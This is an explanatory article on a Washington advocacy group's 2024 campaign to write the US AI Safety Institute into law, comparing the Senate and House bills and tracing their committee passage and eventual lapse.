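# Americans for Responsible Innovation's campaign to write the US AI Safety Institute into law

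## What was the AI Safety Institute, and why did ARI want it written into law?

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) was a small federal office that tested advanced AI models and wrote voluntary guidance on making them safe. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, which has no regulatory power. The Biden administration set up the institute in late 2023 without an act of Congress. Since June 2025 it has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

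Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, campaigned in 2024 for Congress to write the institute into law and increase its funding. It mainly backed a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178), which had a House counterpart in the AI Advancement and Reliability Act (H.R. 9497). Both bills cleared committee but lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

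### An office without a statute

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, which needs no vote in Congress and which the next president can revoke. Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and for "red-teaming", meaning structured tests that look for a system's flaws. The guidelines were to focus especially on "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. The section did not mention an AI Safety Institute or require a new office.

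The Department of Commerce (2023) announced an institute anyway, later the same week, while Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo were in Britain for an international summit on AI safety. The institute would support the work Biden had just assigned to the department: standards for testing models, ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and test environments for outside researchers. Its leaders were Elizabeth Kelly and Elham Tabassi. Kelly came from the White House, and a colleague quoted by the department said she had been a key contributor to Biden's order.

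In May 2024 Raimondo published the institute's plans, which the department summarized in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*. There were no standard metrics for the most advanced models, and methods for testing them were underdeveloped. To address this, the institute proposed to test models itself, write guidelines on evaluation and on reducing risks, and coordinate research with similar institutes abroad.

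The department's review of the year, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), lists the institute's work up to that autumn: agreements with two leading AI developers (OpenAI and Anthropic), one completed test of a new model before its release, and voluntary frameworks for managing the risks of generative AI and dual-use models. Its consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups had grown from over 200 members in February 2024 to about 280. The institute did this with a very small staff, about 30 people in Washington and San Francisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025).

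The institute could not make anyone submit a model for testing. In section 4.2 of the order, Biden did tell the Commerce Secretary to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and red-team results to the government. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. NIST's testing guidance was to shape what the companies reported.

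### What a statute would have added

Congress normally authorizes a federal programme before funding it. An authorization is a law that establishes a body or defines what it may do, and an appropriation is a law that provides the money. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2020) explains that this order is based on the House and Senate's own rules and is not required by any general law or constitutional provision. Congress may therefore fund a body it has never authorized, in which case, according to the Government Accountability Office, the appropriation "carries its own authorization".

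An authorization does not itself provide money. Authorizing laws often name a sum, but the Senate Appropriations Committee, in *Budget Process*, treats such sums as guidance to the members who write the spending bills. AISI could operate lawfully and receive federal money without an authorizing law, and such a law alone would not have funded it, so the case for one had to rest on permanence.

ARI's spokesman, Chris MacKenzie, told TechCrunch in October 2024 that a new president could end the institute by repealing Biden's order, and that a statute would prevent this. Donald Trump was then campaigning on a promise to repeal the order.

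MacKenzie was partly wrong about the mechanism. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the institute stayed open. That month, ARI policy analyst Robusto wrote in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?* that the institute was "not a direct output" of the order, because Commerce had created it under its own longstanding authorities. Robusto added that its staff would carry on unless Trump directed the department to change course. This fits section 4.1 of the order, where Biden assigned tasks to the Commerce Secretary and left the choice of office open.

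The worry behind the argument was still sound. The Center for AI Policy, another Washington advocacy group and ARI's ally in the campaign, stated it more precisely in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. An administrative decision inside an agency had created AISI, so a decision at department level could narrow its work or abolish it. If so, the institute was more exposed than MacKenzie suggested, because a hostile administration could have abolished it without repealing the order. Repeal still did damage because it removed the institute's stated reason for existing, and Robusto expected "intense scrutiny" to follow. A statute would have prevented the executive from abolishing the institute on its own, but it would have done much less to stop an administration from denying it staff or changing its priorities.

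### The organisation behind the campaign

ARI was barely older than the institute. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, and Eric Gastfriend, who had founded a health technology company, started it in late 2023 and launched it publicly on 6 March 2024. Carson is president and Gastfriend is executive director. Their launch statement, *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024), set out three areas of work: harms that AI already causes, national security, and risks that have only begun to appear.

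ARI is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that may lobby far more freely than a charity, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from their taxes. It began small, with revenue of $501,673, expenses of $23,064 and no employees in 2023, according to tax data in Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*.

ARI's founders said at the launch that the group was funded by individuals and not by industry. Foundations and other organisations have since begun funding it too. Open Philanthropy recorded a two-year grant of $3 million in *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support*, under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. ARI's web page *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction* lists as supporters Inclusive Abundance Action, Omidyar Network, Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy's current name) and individuals, including both founders. ARI says it takes no money from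 for-profit corporations or non-US entities.

ARI's lobbying disclosures give little detail about the campaign. In its report for the third quarter of 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) declared $230,000 in lobbying expenses and named two in-house lobbyists. Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Satya Thallam had worked at the White House budget office. ARI described the subject of their lobbying as "the responsible governance of artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". The only legislation it listed was the Commerce-Justice-State spending bills for fiscal year 2025, which fund NIST; it did not list S. 4178 or H.R. 9497.

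ARI also hired outside lobbyists that year. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* lists among them Adam Hechavarria, a former legislative director to Senator Todd Young. Young, an Indiana Republican, led S. 4178 with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State. The connection is suggestive, but the registration again covers only AI governance in general and is not evidence that Hechavarria ever raised the bill with Young's office.

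ARI was active on the bills, though these filings might suggest otherwise. It sent the first of its two coalition letters that quarter, and later in the year it gave Cantwell and Young an award as "Responsible AI Champions", with S. 4178 among the reasons for Cantwell's (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). The filings don't show how much the campaign cost, because the $230,000 covers everything that ARI lobbied Congress about in those three months.

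### The July letter

ARI organised both letters with the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies. They sent the first on 29 July 2024, two days before the Senate Commerce Committee was due to consider S. 4178. They addressed it to Cantwell, who chaired that committee; Ted Cruz, its senior Republican and later the bill's main critic; and Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the chair and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee. Forty-nine organisations signed it, including ARI and ITI.

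The signatories asked the committees to authorize AISI but named no bill. Cantwell's staff read the request more narrowly, and the Senate Commerce Committee announced in *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* that the signatories were urging passage of the Cantwell-Young bill. That goes further than the letter's text, but the reading is understandable, since Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*, had pointed to the committee's coming vote on legislation to authorize the institute.

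In July the coalition made a commercial argument. It said that many businesses see how AI could help them but hold back because they fear the risks. Voluntary standards would reassure them, more of them would adopt AI, and the United States would keep its lead in setting standards. Companies outside the technology industry had the most to gain, because few of them can afford to design their own tests.

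The evidence for this chain was thin. In a December 2023 survey, about half of small businesses saw data privacy (52%) and uncertainty over regulation (50%) as barriers to adopting AI. This shows that businesses were hesitant, but not that guidelines from NIST would remove their hesitation. To support that second claim, the coalition relied on an analogy with NIST's Privacy Framework, an earlier voluntary tool, and on testimonials from two of the framework's users. It also quoted praise for AISI from two members of the institute's consortium, one of which was ITI, the letter's co-organiser.

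### The October letter

By 21 October both bills had cleared committee, and the coalition addressed its second letter to the leaders of both parties in the House and the Senate. This time it named S. 4178 and H.R. 9497 and asked both chambers to agree on a final text before the Congress ended. In ARI's announcement, *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*, Carson called authorization "the single most important AI policy lawmakers can pass" that year.

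The coalition also changed its main argument from business adoption, the focus of the July letter, to international competition. It argued that other countries were founding safety institutes and would write the rules if the United States did not lead. It described the institute it wanted more precisely, as one that would do research and test AI systems before their deployment, whereas in July it had focused on guidelines and standards. AISI had meanwhile signed its agreements with developers, so the coalition was asking Congress to write into law work that had already begun.

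Neither letter contains MacKenzie's argument about a new president. In October, the coalition wrote of giving NIST "certainty" but did not elaborate. The omission was probably deliberate, because the coalition was seeking Republican votes two weeks before a presidential election, and a warning about the Republican candidate would not have helped much.

The October letter has 66 signatories. Thirty-eight had also signed the July letter, counting the Inclusive Abundance Initiative and Inclusive Abundance Action as one organisation, and 28 were new. Twenty-two of the new signatories were companies. Anthropic and Google were the most important, because Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had already signed in July and the list now included most of the leading American developers. The chipmakers AMD, Intel and Micron, the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and Hugging Face, which hosts openly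 available models, also signed.

Eleven of the original signatories did not sign again. They include the Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 call to pause the training of the most powerful models, the Free Software Foundation, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which is a scientific society, and a few small firms such as BABL AI and SandboxAQ. Their absence proves little, since a group may have missed the deadline or never received the new draft. Some safety advocates, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and the Center for AI Policy, signed both times. But industry made up a larger share of the second list.

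These organisations wanted the same law for different reasons, most of which have to be inferred from their positions. A developer such as OpenAI or Google would get a technically competent partner in government that could neither fine it nor block a product, and a say in the standards that customers might come to expect. Buyers of AI, such as the retailers in the National Retail Federation, would get tests they could not build themselves. Government contractors had a further interest. Days after the October letter, Biden's national security memorandum on AI made the institute the centre of the government's testing of advanced models, according to the Department of Commerce.

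Universities and research groups stood to gain a lasting place in the institute's work. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) mentioned that it belonged to the consortium when it explained its support. The safety groups cared about the testing itself. The Center for AI Policy worried that the American institute would fall behind Britain's, which had more resources.

ARI was closer to the safety groups than its partnership with a trade association might suggest. The ten principles on its website include "building regulatory muscle" and "avoiding regulatory capture", and probably few of ITI's members signed to strengthen regulation. The coalition could hold together because the institute only ran tests and published advice, which companies that wanted no regulator could support alongside advocates who eventually hoped for one.

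The campaign continued after Trump's victory. On 21 November, ARI joined other organisations in a further appeal, the *Group Letter to Congressional Leadership on AI Bills* (2024). The two AISI bills were only part of the letter's list, which also included measures on computing power for researchers and the government's own use of AI.

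## What would the Senate and House bills have done?

Both bills would have required NIST to run a unit that studies and tests AI systems with their developers' consent, but neither would have given the unit power over AI companies. The bills differed in what the unit had to do, how long it would last and whether they specified any funding for it.

### The Senate bill as introduced

Cantwell and Young introduced S. 4178 on 18 April 2024 with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), would have required the Under Secretary of Commerce for Standards and Technology, who runs NIST, to establish an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute" within one year and to appoint its director.

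The bills would have let the director hire whatever full-time staff the work needed. NIST has a special authority to recruit a few technical experts outside the normal federal hiring process, and the bills would have raised the limit from 15 experts to 30 and extended the authority to the end of 2035. The director could also have accepted gifts from private donors, though not from foreign governments.

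The institute's mission would have been to help companies and agencies develop voluntary ways to assess AI systems, help the federal government use AI, and write guidelines to promote technical standards and innovation. The bill also gave it 20 functions. These included measuring how safe and reliable models are, regularly evaluating their capabilities with outside partners, examining what happens when other developers retrain a model for their own products, and writing guidelines for agencies on tracking incidents in which AI causes harm. Some functions repeated one-off tasks from section 4.1 of Biden's order, such as extending NIST's existing guidance on risk and secure software to generative AI, and would have made them ongoing duties.

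### What the substitute changed

For the committee's July meeting, Cantwell and Young wrote a substitute amendment to replace the whole text of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act*. They cut the deadline for setting up the institute from a year to 90 days, which would have been easy to meet because the institute already existed. They also wrote the institute into the National Institute of Standards and Technology Act, the law that governs NIST, with no expiry date.

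The substitute cut the institute's functions from 20 to seven and kept only the first part of its mission, helping companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. It dropped incident tracking and the study of retrained models. Under the April version, the institute was to "perform" evaluations with its partners, including red-teaming where the director saw fit. Under the substitute, it would assess AI systems but only "support" red-teaming. The substitute also replaced guidelines for "safe" development with best practices for "reliable and secure" development, and in the section creating the institute, the word "safety" now appeared only in the institute's name.

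The cut was less severe in law than it looks, because NIST could have given the institute work beyond the seven functions listed in the substitute. The substitute's functions "include" those seven, whereas the April list was closed (the functions "are as follows"). But Congress would have guaranteed much less of the institute's work.

The substitute also dropped the requirement to appoint a director. This may have been careless drafting, because a later clause still mentions "the Director of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute". NIST could have appointed one anyway, and Elizabeth Kelly already held the job.

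Cantwell and Young kept the consortium of companies, researchers and civil society groups, which NIST's director would have to consult at least quarterly. They added protection for companies that shared information, letting each company decide which of its submissions were confidential. Only the company and the institute could see those submissions, which would be exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. NIST could give other agencies and the public only combined information that did not identify its source.

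The substitute, like the April bill, gave NIST no new enforcement authority. The version the committee reported to the Senate in December barred entities controlled or influenced by certain foreign governments, including China's and Russia's, from using the institute's resources. That ban was not in the substitute Cantwell and Young filed, so it came from the committee's amendments.

### The testbeds

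Most of the bill's detail on dangerous capabilities was in a separate programme of testbeds, which are facilities or other set-ups for running rigorous, repeatable tests. Under the substitute, NIST and the Department of Energy would have had a year to establish the programme together. The department runs the national laboratories, which have some of the government's most powerful computers and can handle classified work.

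The two agencies would have had to prioritize finding security vulnerabilities in AI systems. The listed concerns were AI that can carry out cyberattacks on its own, weaknesses in AI software, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and threats to infrastructure and energy supplies. The agencies would also have had to consider whether their tests would work on models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might help someone create a pandemic or a biological weapon. Where practical, they would have designed tests for different levels of computing power, so that a tester without a supercomputer could run some of them.

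Developers could volunteer their foundation models for testing under the same programme. The April version put the institute's director in charge of this work and listed what it should cover, including unexpected behaviour and public reports of the findings. The substitute dropped the list, had NIST and the Department of Energy run the testing jointly, and assigned the institute no role. It also opened voluntary testing to AI agents and robots built on foundation models.

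The testbed programme would also end seven years after the bill became law, though the institute would not. NIST would have to reimburse the laboratories for their computers and staff time unless the requirement was waived. It could not spend the Energy Department's money, and the bill provided no funding for these costs.

### The House bill

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9497 on 9 September 2024 with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and the two leaders of the House Science Committee, Lucas and Lofgren. The bill, the *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST. A spokesperson quoted by FedScoop called it more "stripped down" than the Senate's proposal because it would authorize only a center and a consortium.

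The House bill left "safety" out of the center's name but included it in the mission, the reverse of Cantwell and Young's substitute. The center would have advanced the measurement of AI "reliability, robustness, resilience, security, and safety" and helped develop voluntary standards for all five. It would have been required to support research on risks over several timescales and assess how AI could endanger the economy or national security. Employees, consortium members and the public would also have had a confidential way to report breaches of scientific integrity.

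| | S. 4178, as reported by committee | H.R. 9497, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for setting up the body | 90 days | None; depends on appropriations |
| Head | Not specified | The Under Secretary or a designee |
| Limit on special expert hires at NIST | 30, until the end of 2035 | 15, until 2029 |
| Reports to Congress | Two on the testbeds; yearly on the consortium | Yearly on the whole center's budget and goals; one on the consortium |
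| Testbed programme | Yes | No |
| Sum named for the body | None | $10 million for fiscal year 2025 |
| Expiry | None for the institute; seven years for the testbeds | Six years for the center |

The House committee amended H.R. 9497 before approving it on 11 September, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024*. The approved version kept the $10 million, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Summary Estimates of Legislation Ordered Reported* (2024), published on 18 December. The office did not estimate when NIST would spend the money, and it found that the bill placed no mandates on private companies.

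None of the 2024 versions of S. 4178, the main Senate bill ARI backed, specified an amount of money for the institute. The only amount in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate of the bill was $500,000 to $1.25 million a year for a new nonprofit foundation to support NIST's work in general, and that would have come out of money already authorized for the Commerce Department. ARI was also asking Congress for more money, but it had to pursue that separately from the bill.

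### If a developer said no

Suppose a company had trained a powerful new model and declined to let NIST test it before release.

Under S. 4178 the institute could work only with "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". Before a product's release, it would have only what the company had chosen to publish. After release, it could probably test the product as any customer can, but it could not demand the model's internal workings, an unrestricted version or the company's own test results. Testing under the testbed programme was also voluntary, and that part of the bill could not force a company to reveal trade secrets or confidential business information. The institute could not fine the company or delay the release.

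H.R. 9497 would have had much the same result. The center could have evaluated public models and studied how they might threaten national security, but the sponsors stated that nothing in the bill required a company to share data or gave any agency regulatory authority. The sponsors also left existing reporting duties unchanged, so Commerce could still have sought red-team results under section 4.2 of Biden's order while that order was in force.

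The bills differ in what could happen after a company agrees to testing and the tests reveal a dangerous capability. H.R. 9497 would have barred federal, state, local and tribal agencies from regulating the company using information it had shared with NIST for the center's work. An agency could still act on the same facts if it learned them elsewhere. S. 4178 had no such ban, but its confidentiality rule might have had a similar effect, because other agencies could not see what the company had marked confidential. It is unclear from the bill's text whether the institute's own test results would count as the company's confidential content.

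### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

Tsalidis and Klein (2024) compared the bills provision by provision in *How Does FAIIA Compare to AIARA?*, which the Future of Life Institute published on 14 November 2024. They judged S. 4178 "marginally better" and urged Congress to combine the strongest parts of both bills. They valued the legal footing that either bill would provide because the AI Safety Institute could then plan longer research projects without fearing that a president would end them.

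They preferred the Senate bill for its testbeds, its more detailed functions and its work on defending AI systems against attack. In the House bill, they liked the broader mission and the yearly reports on the whole center. They objected to some of the Senate committee's amendments, including one that excluded China from the bill's proposed international alliances on AI standards. They thought some technical contact with China on safety would benefit the United States.

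Their sharpest criticism was of the House ban on using shared information for regulation, which they called "highly risky". They argued that if a test showed that a model threatened the public, officials should be free to act on it. They wanted the ban removed even if Congress otherwise passed H.R. 9497 unchanged. This strong objection makes ARI's position awkward, because one of ARI's own principles is "building regulatory muscle", yet the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists it among the bill's supporters, next to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and ITI. ARI may have thought a permanent center was worth accepting the ban.

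The comparison is less reliable on resources. Tsalidis and Klein wrote that the House bill allowed 15 staff and the Senate bill 30, and called both numbers too small. But those figures limit only the experts NIST may hire through its special authority, and neither bill capped the body's total staff. Their point about money is sounder. They contrasted the House bill's $10 million with the £100 million that Britain initially gave its own institute, and noted that the Senate bill offered nothing comparable.

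### The dispute over voluntary testing

Tsalidis and Klein also criticized both bills for relying on voluntary cooperation. They argued that this would probably make it hard for the institute to fulfil its mission, and that few companies might join the Senate bill's model-testing programme. They wanted the institute to test models directly, since it could offer expertise that companies lack and would have no commercial interest in the result.

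The Senate sponsors had defended the voluntary approach in April mainly as good for innovation. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper, Blackburn Introduce Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI*, Young said voluntary standards would create "a fertile environment for AI innovation while accounting for potential risks". Blackburn wanted to make sure government "helps, rather than hinders" the technology.

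A more direct reply to the criticism is that companies work with NIST because it does not regulate them. A developer takes little legal risk in showing an unreleased model to an agency that cannot punish it, and might share far less with one that could. The confidentiality rule in S. 4178 and the ban in H.R. 9497 both fit this reasoning. By the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to work with the institute although no law obliged them to, which is some evidence for it.

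However, the cooperation of two companies does not show that the rest would follow, and the company with the most worrying model has the most reason to refuse. Developers may also have cooperated partly to head off stricter rules, and could become less willing once that threat faded. Even the R Street Institute's *Future of AI Innovation Act Improves Responsible AI Innovation in Federal Government*, a favourable review of the April bill from a free-market think tank, ended by calling for market forces and government incentives to keep companies from rushing unsafe products to market. Neither bill offered companies much incentive beyond free expert testing and a say in the standards.

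## Why did the bill clear committee and then fail?

S. 4178 got through committee because Ted Cruz, its main opponent, won some changes and then let it pass without a recorded vote. It failed because Cruz and a few other Senate Republicans still objected to it in December, when it could realistically pass only as part of a larger bill. By then their party had won the election, and they could safely wait.

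### A late start

The committee stage took longer than the sponsors wanted. In mid-May 2024, *Senate Commerce to take up AI bills next week* (Axios, 2024) reported that the committee would probably vote on S. 4178 on 22 May, but the vote did not happen that day. *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), by the law firm DLA Piper, later said that the committee had pulled the bill from a scheduled meeting. But according to *Senate Commerce scheduling delays tech action* (Axios, 2024), the committee had never confirmed the date or given formal notice of it.

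The delay came mostly from the committee's work on issues other than AI. The committee had spent the spring on a large aviation bill and was then stuck on Cantwell's plan for spectrum, the radio frequencies used by phone networks and the military. Young said in June that the spectrum talks had delayed his AI bills. Cruz, who had a competing spectrum bill, pointed out that the chair controls the calendar, while a Senate aide accused Republicans of "throwing sand in the gears".

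The committee finally met on 31 July, just before the August recess in an election year. Mintz, another law firm, judged in its briefing *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024) that the bills were unlikely to pass on their own and that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, probably meant to attach them to must-pass legislation at the end of the year. An earlier vote would have given the sponsors more time to bargain, though nothing suggests that Cruz would have been easier to satisfy in May.

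### The markup of 31 July

Cruz had filed dozens of amendments, according to Axios' *Senate Commerce leaders splinter on AI* (2024). The most drastic would have replaced all of S. 4178, including the institute, with a ten-year moratorium on the AI regulations in Biden's executive order and in the "AI Bill of Rights", a set of White House principles. It would also have required Congress to approve every major AI rule from the Commerce Department.

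The committee had 33 bills on its agenda. Cantwell opened by entering ARI's July letter into the record and cited it again in debate, saying it was hard to get Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, and Palantir, a defence contractor, to sign the same letter. Forbes published a recording of the meeting, which includes the exchange and shows what happened to Cruz's amendments.

| Proposal | Outcome |
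|---|---|
| Ban compulsory environmental assessments of AI | Rejected, 12–14 |
| Repeal Biden's executive order on AI | Rejected, 12–14 |
| Require Congress to approve agreements with foreign governments on AI regulation | Rejected, 11–15 |
| Replace the whole bill, removing the institute | Filed; no vote at the meeting |
| Bar federal policies that encourage "equitable" AI design (section 304) | Accepted |
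| Certify and audit temporary fellows (section 305; probably Cruz's) | Accepted |

Cantwell responded to the repeal amendment by saying that none of the bills before the committee contained the executive order. All 12 Republicans who voted supported repeal, including Young, Blackburn and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, who all sponsored S. 4178. These three evidently saw no contradiction in scrapping Biden's order and keeping the institute. This was useful for ARI, since a statute could only protect the institute from a Republican president if some Republicans wanted the institute without the order.

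The amendment on foreign agreements drew the sharpest exchange. Cruz complained that the Commerce Department had made a deal with Britain's AI safety institute and published almost nothing about it. He presented his amendment as a way of keeping Congress informed, but the text he read out went further and barred such agreements from taking effect until both chambers approved them. Cantwell objected that officials would need a vote of Congress to study aerospace materials with Japan. This was a poor example because the amendment covered only agreements about overseeing and regulating private-sector AI. Young was the only Republican to vote with the Democrats on this amendment.

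Accounts of the meeting differ on Cruz's attempt to remove the institute. DLA Piper listed it among his unsuccessful efforts. In December, Axios reported that Cruz had raised the replacement amendment at a markup and that no other senator supported it. The recording shows no vote on the amendment, so Cruz most likely filed it and chose not to call it up.

The committee then approved S. 4178 by voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" together and nobody counts, so the result does not show how many Republicans were in favour. The committee took a roll call vote on the next contested AI bill, the CREATE AI Act, which would have given researchers access to computing power. It passed 19–7, and all seven votes against came from Republicans.

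Cruz said at the end that he had let several bills go through by voice vote "in the interest of moving forward". Many needed considerable work, he said, and he would not support a number of them on the Senate floor until that work was done.

### Section 304: the ban on encouraging equitable design

Several of Cruz's amendments passed, including one aimed at AI ethics policies, as the newsletter Transformer reported that week. Axios' *Senate Commerce approves AI and telecom bills* (2024) and DLA Piper mentioned only his failed amendments. The motion to approve the bill already incorporated two amendments from Cruz, along with others from Young, North Carolina Republican Ted Budd and Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz. The committee never voted on these separately.

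The ethics amendment became section 304 of the bill that the U.S. Senate printed in December. The section would have required the president, acting through the White House science office, to issue a directive to all federal agencies within seven days of the bill becoming law. The directive would have barred any rule, policy or guidance that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 listed ideas.

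Most of the 13 are general statements about race and sex, for example that one race is inherently superior or that the United States is fundamentally racist. Few agencies were likely to put those in a technical guideline. The last four deal with AI and would have changed what agencies do. They include the ideas that AI should be designed "in an equitable way that prevents disparate impacts", that developers should alter training data for that purpose, and that they should assess a system's effect on equity before release.

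A disparate impact occurs when a rule or tool that looks neutral hurts one group more than another. A program that ranks job applicants might not be given their sex and still reject far more women, because it has learned from a company's past hiring. A disparate impact assessment compares the results for each group to find such gaps. Under section 304, NIST could not have recommended an assessment meant to make a system more equitable, even in voluntary guidance. That would have restricted work NIST was already doing. Cruz complained at the markup that NIST's new guidance on generative AI listed the amplification of "historical, societal and systemic biases" among the technology's risks. The section also applied to every other agency with a policy on AI.

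No Democrat explained at the markup why the party had accepted section 304, and no one spoke against it. It was most likely one of the concessions Democrats made to get a quick vote. The replacement amendment that Cruz filed had contained a similar directive, with the same phrase about the United States being "fundamentally racist or sexist", so section 304 appears to be left over from that amendment after he dropped the rest. Cantwell had 33 bills to get through and an opponent with enough amendments to fill the day. Democrats may also have expected to remove the section later, since merging the bill with the much narrower House version would have given them a chance to do so.

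Section 304 drew little public criticism. In Roll Call's *Schumer's AI road map might take GOP detour* (2024), Frank Torres of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, warned more broadly that unchecked use of AI decisions in areas such as employment and housing could leave people refused loans or paying more for them, but he did not mention the section. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank whose data centre had signed ARI's July letter, told Roll Call that Congress had little interest in dealing with bias.

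### Section 305: temporary fellows

Section 305 set rules for "temporary fellows", which it defined broadly as any fellow, contractor, consultant or other person who works for an agency without being a federal employee. Before a fellow could work on AI or other emerging technologies under the act, the fellow and the head of the agency would both have had to certify that the fellow would perform no "inherently governmental" functions, which are the decisions that only public officials should make. Copies would have gone to the White House budget office and the leaders of four committees in Congress. Each agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, would have reported every year on how many fellows the agency used, what they did and who paid them.

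Cruz probably wrote section 305, though the printed bill doesn't name its author. He had two amendments accepted, one of which became section 304. Section 305 also fits a complaint in his opening statement, which the committee's Republicans published as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. He said AI companies "systematically place former employees inside the government" to write the rules for their own products.

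The section on fellows only loosely addressed Cruz's complaint. Someone who left an AI company for a federal job would have been exempt as a government employee. The section also left out Congress, although Cruz had accused companies of placing people there too. It would mainly have exposed arrangements in which an outside organisation pays for someone to work at an agency. Disclosing these arrangements is reasonable, whatever one thinks of the rest of his argument. The sponsors seem to have agreed, since the version they introduced in the next U.S. Congress, in 2026, kept the section on fellows but had no counterpart to section 304.

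### Was it regulatory capture?

Cruz's complaint about fellows was part of a larger charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it to its advantage. He said wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate the dangers of their products and ask the government to restrain them, while their former employees, now in government, write the frameworks and bills. The companies then applaud the new bureaucracy, he said, because it burdens their smaller competitors more. He expected American innovation to suffer and China to benefit.

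Cantwell had answered this before Cruz spoke, saying that the bill "does not include any new requirement on companies". Its text contains no such requirement. Later in the meeting, Cruz came close to conceding the point when he attacked a different bill, by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, as "the only AI bill being considered today that contemplates mandatory standards".

His better argument was that NIST would write a voluntary framework, other agencies would adopt it, and companies would end up facing audits, certificates and environmental assessments. Voluntary standards do sometimes become mandatory this way. But another agency would have to take that step using powers it already had, and S. 4178 did not tell any agency to do so. In fact, Sen. Blackburn's office stressed in *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* that the bill would require the government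 to identify regulations that were holding AI back.

The list of corporate supporters is some evidence for Cruz's account. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the July letter, and a sceptic can fairly ask why companies of that size wanted a federal institute. However, the signatories also included small AI companies such as Leela AI and Trustible, the open-model research group EleutherAI, and the National Retail Federation, whose members buy AI. These organisations would be among those harmed if the institute became a barrier to entry. Cruz's account would also predict that the letter hyped the technology's dangers, but it did not. The signatories argued mostly that standards would help ordinary businesses adopt AI.

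Capture in Cruz's sense requires a cost that large companies can bear and small ones cannot, and the bill imposed none. A milder concern is harder to dismiss, which is that the largest developers would probably have had the most influence over the consortium's standards because they have the most staff to send and the most test results to share. Cruz did not make that argument, and rules on who sits in the consortium would have addressed it without removing the institute.

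He also said Congress should stick to "targeted" measures against risks that already exist, and gave cybersecurity vulnerabilities as an example. Finding such vulnerabilities was a priority of the testbeds in S. 4178.

### An easier passage in the House

On 11 September, the House Science Committee considered nine AI bills, including H.R. 9497, which ARI endorsed. It approved H.R. 9497, as amended, by voice vote, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2024), *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, told members that the two parties had already agreed on every bill and amendment.

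Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chair and a sponsor, introduced the nine bills by saying that they did not "impose regulations and burdensome requirements". Cantwell had given the same assurance in the Senate, but Republicans seem to have accepted it more easily when it came from a fellow Republican and concerned a center without "safety" in its name.

### After the election

On 5 November Trump won the presidency and Republicans won the Senate. The old Congress had about two months left, and supporters of the institute were hopeful. Jay Obernolte, the House bill's Republican sponsor, told NOTUS he was "highly confident" that at least part of it would pass, perhaps in the annual defence bill, the NDAA (*Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*). Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who had just joined the Senate bill as a sponsor, thought it made more sense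 to gather AI experts at NIST than to have every agency hire its own. By December the Senate bill, S. 4178, had nine sponsors, including four Republicans and Schumer.

Schumer and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, had agreed to try to pass AI legislation before the end of the year. The NDAA was the obvious bill to attach it to, because it nearly always passes and a measure inside it needs no separate vote. A standalone bill can pass the Senate quickly only if no senator objects. If one does, the majority leader has to spend days of floor time on the bill and find 60 votes, and in December Schumer was using his floor time to confirm nominees.

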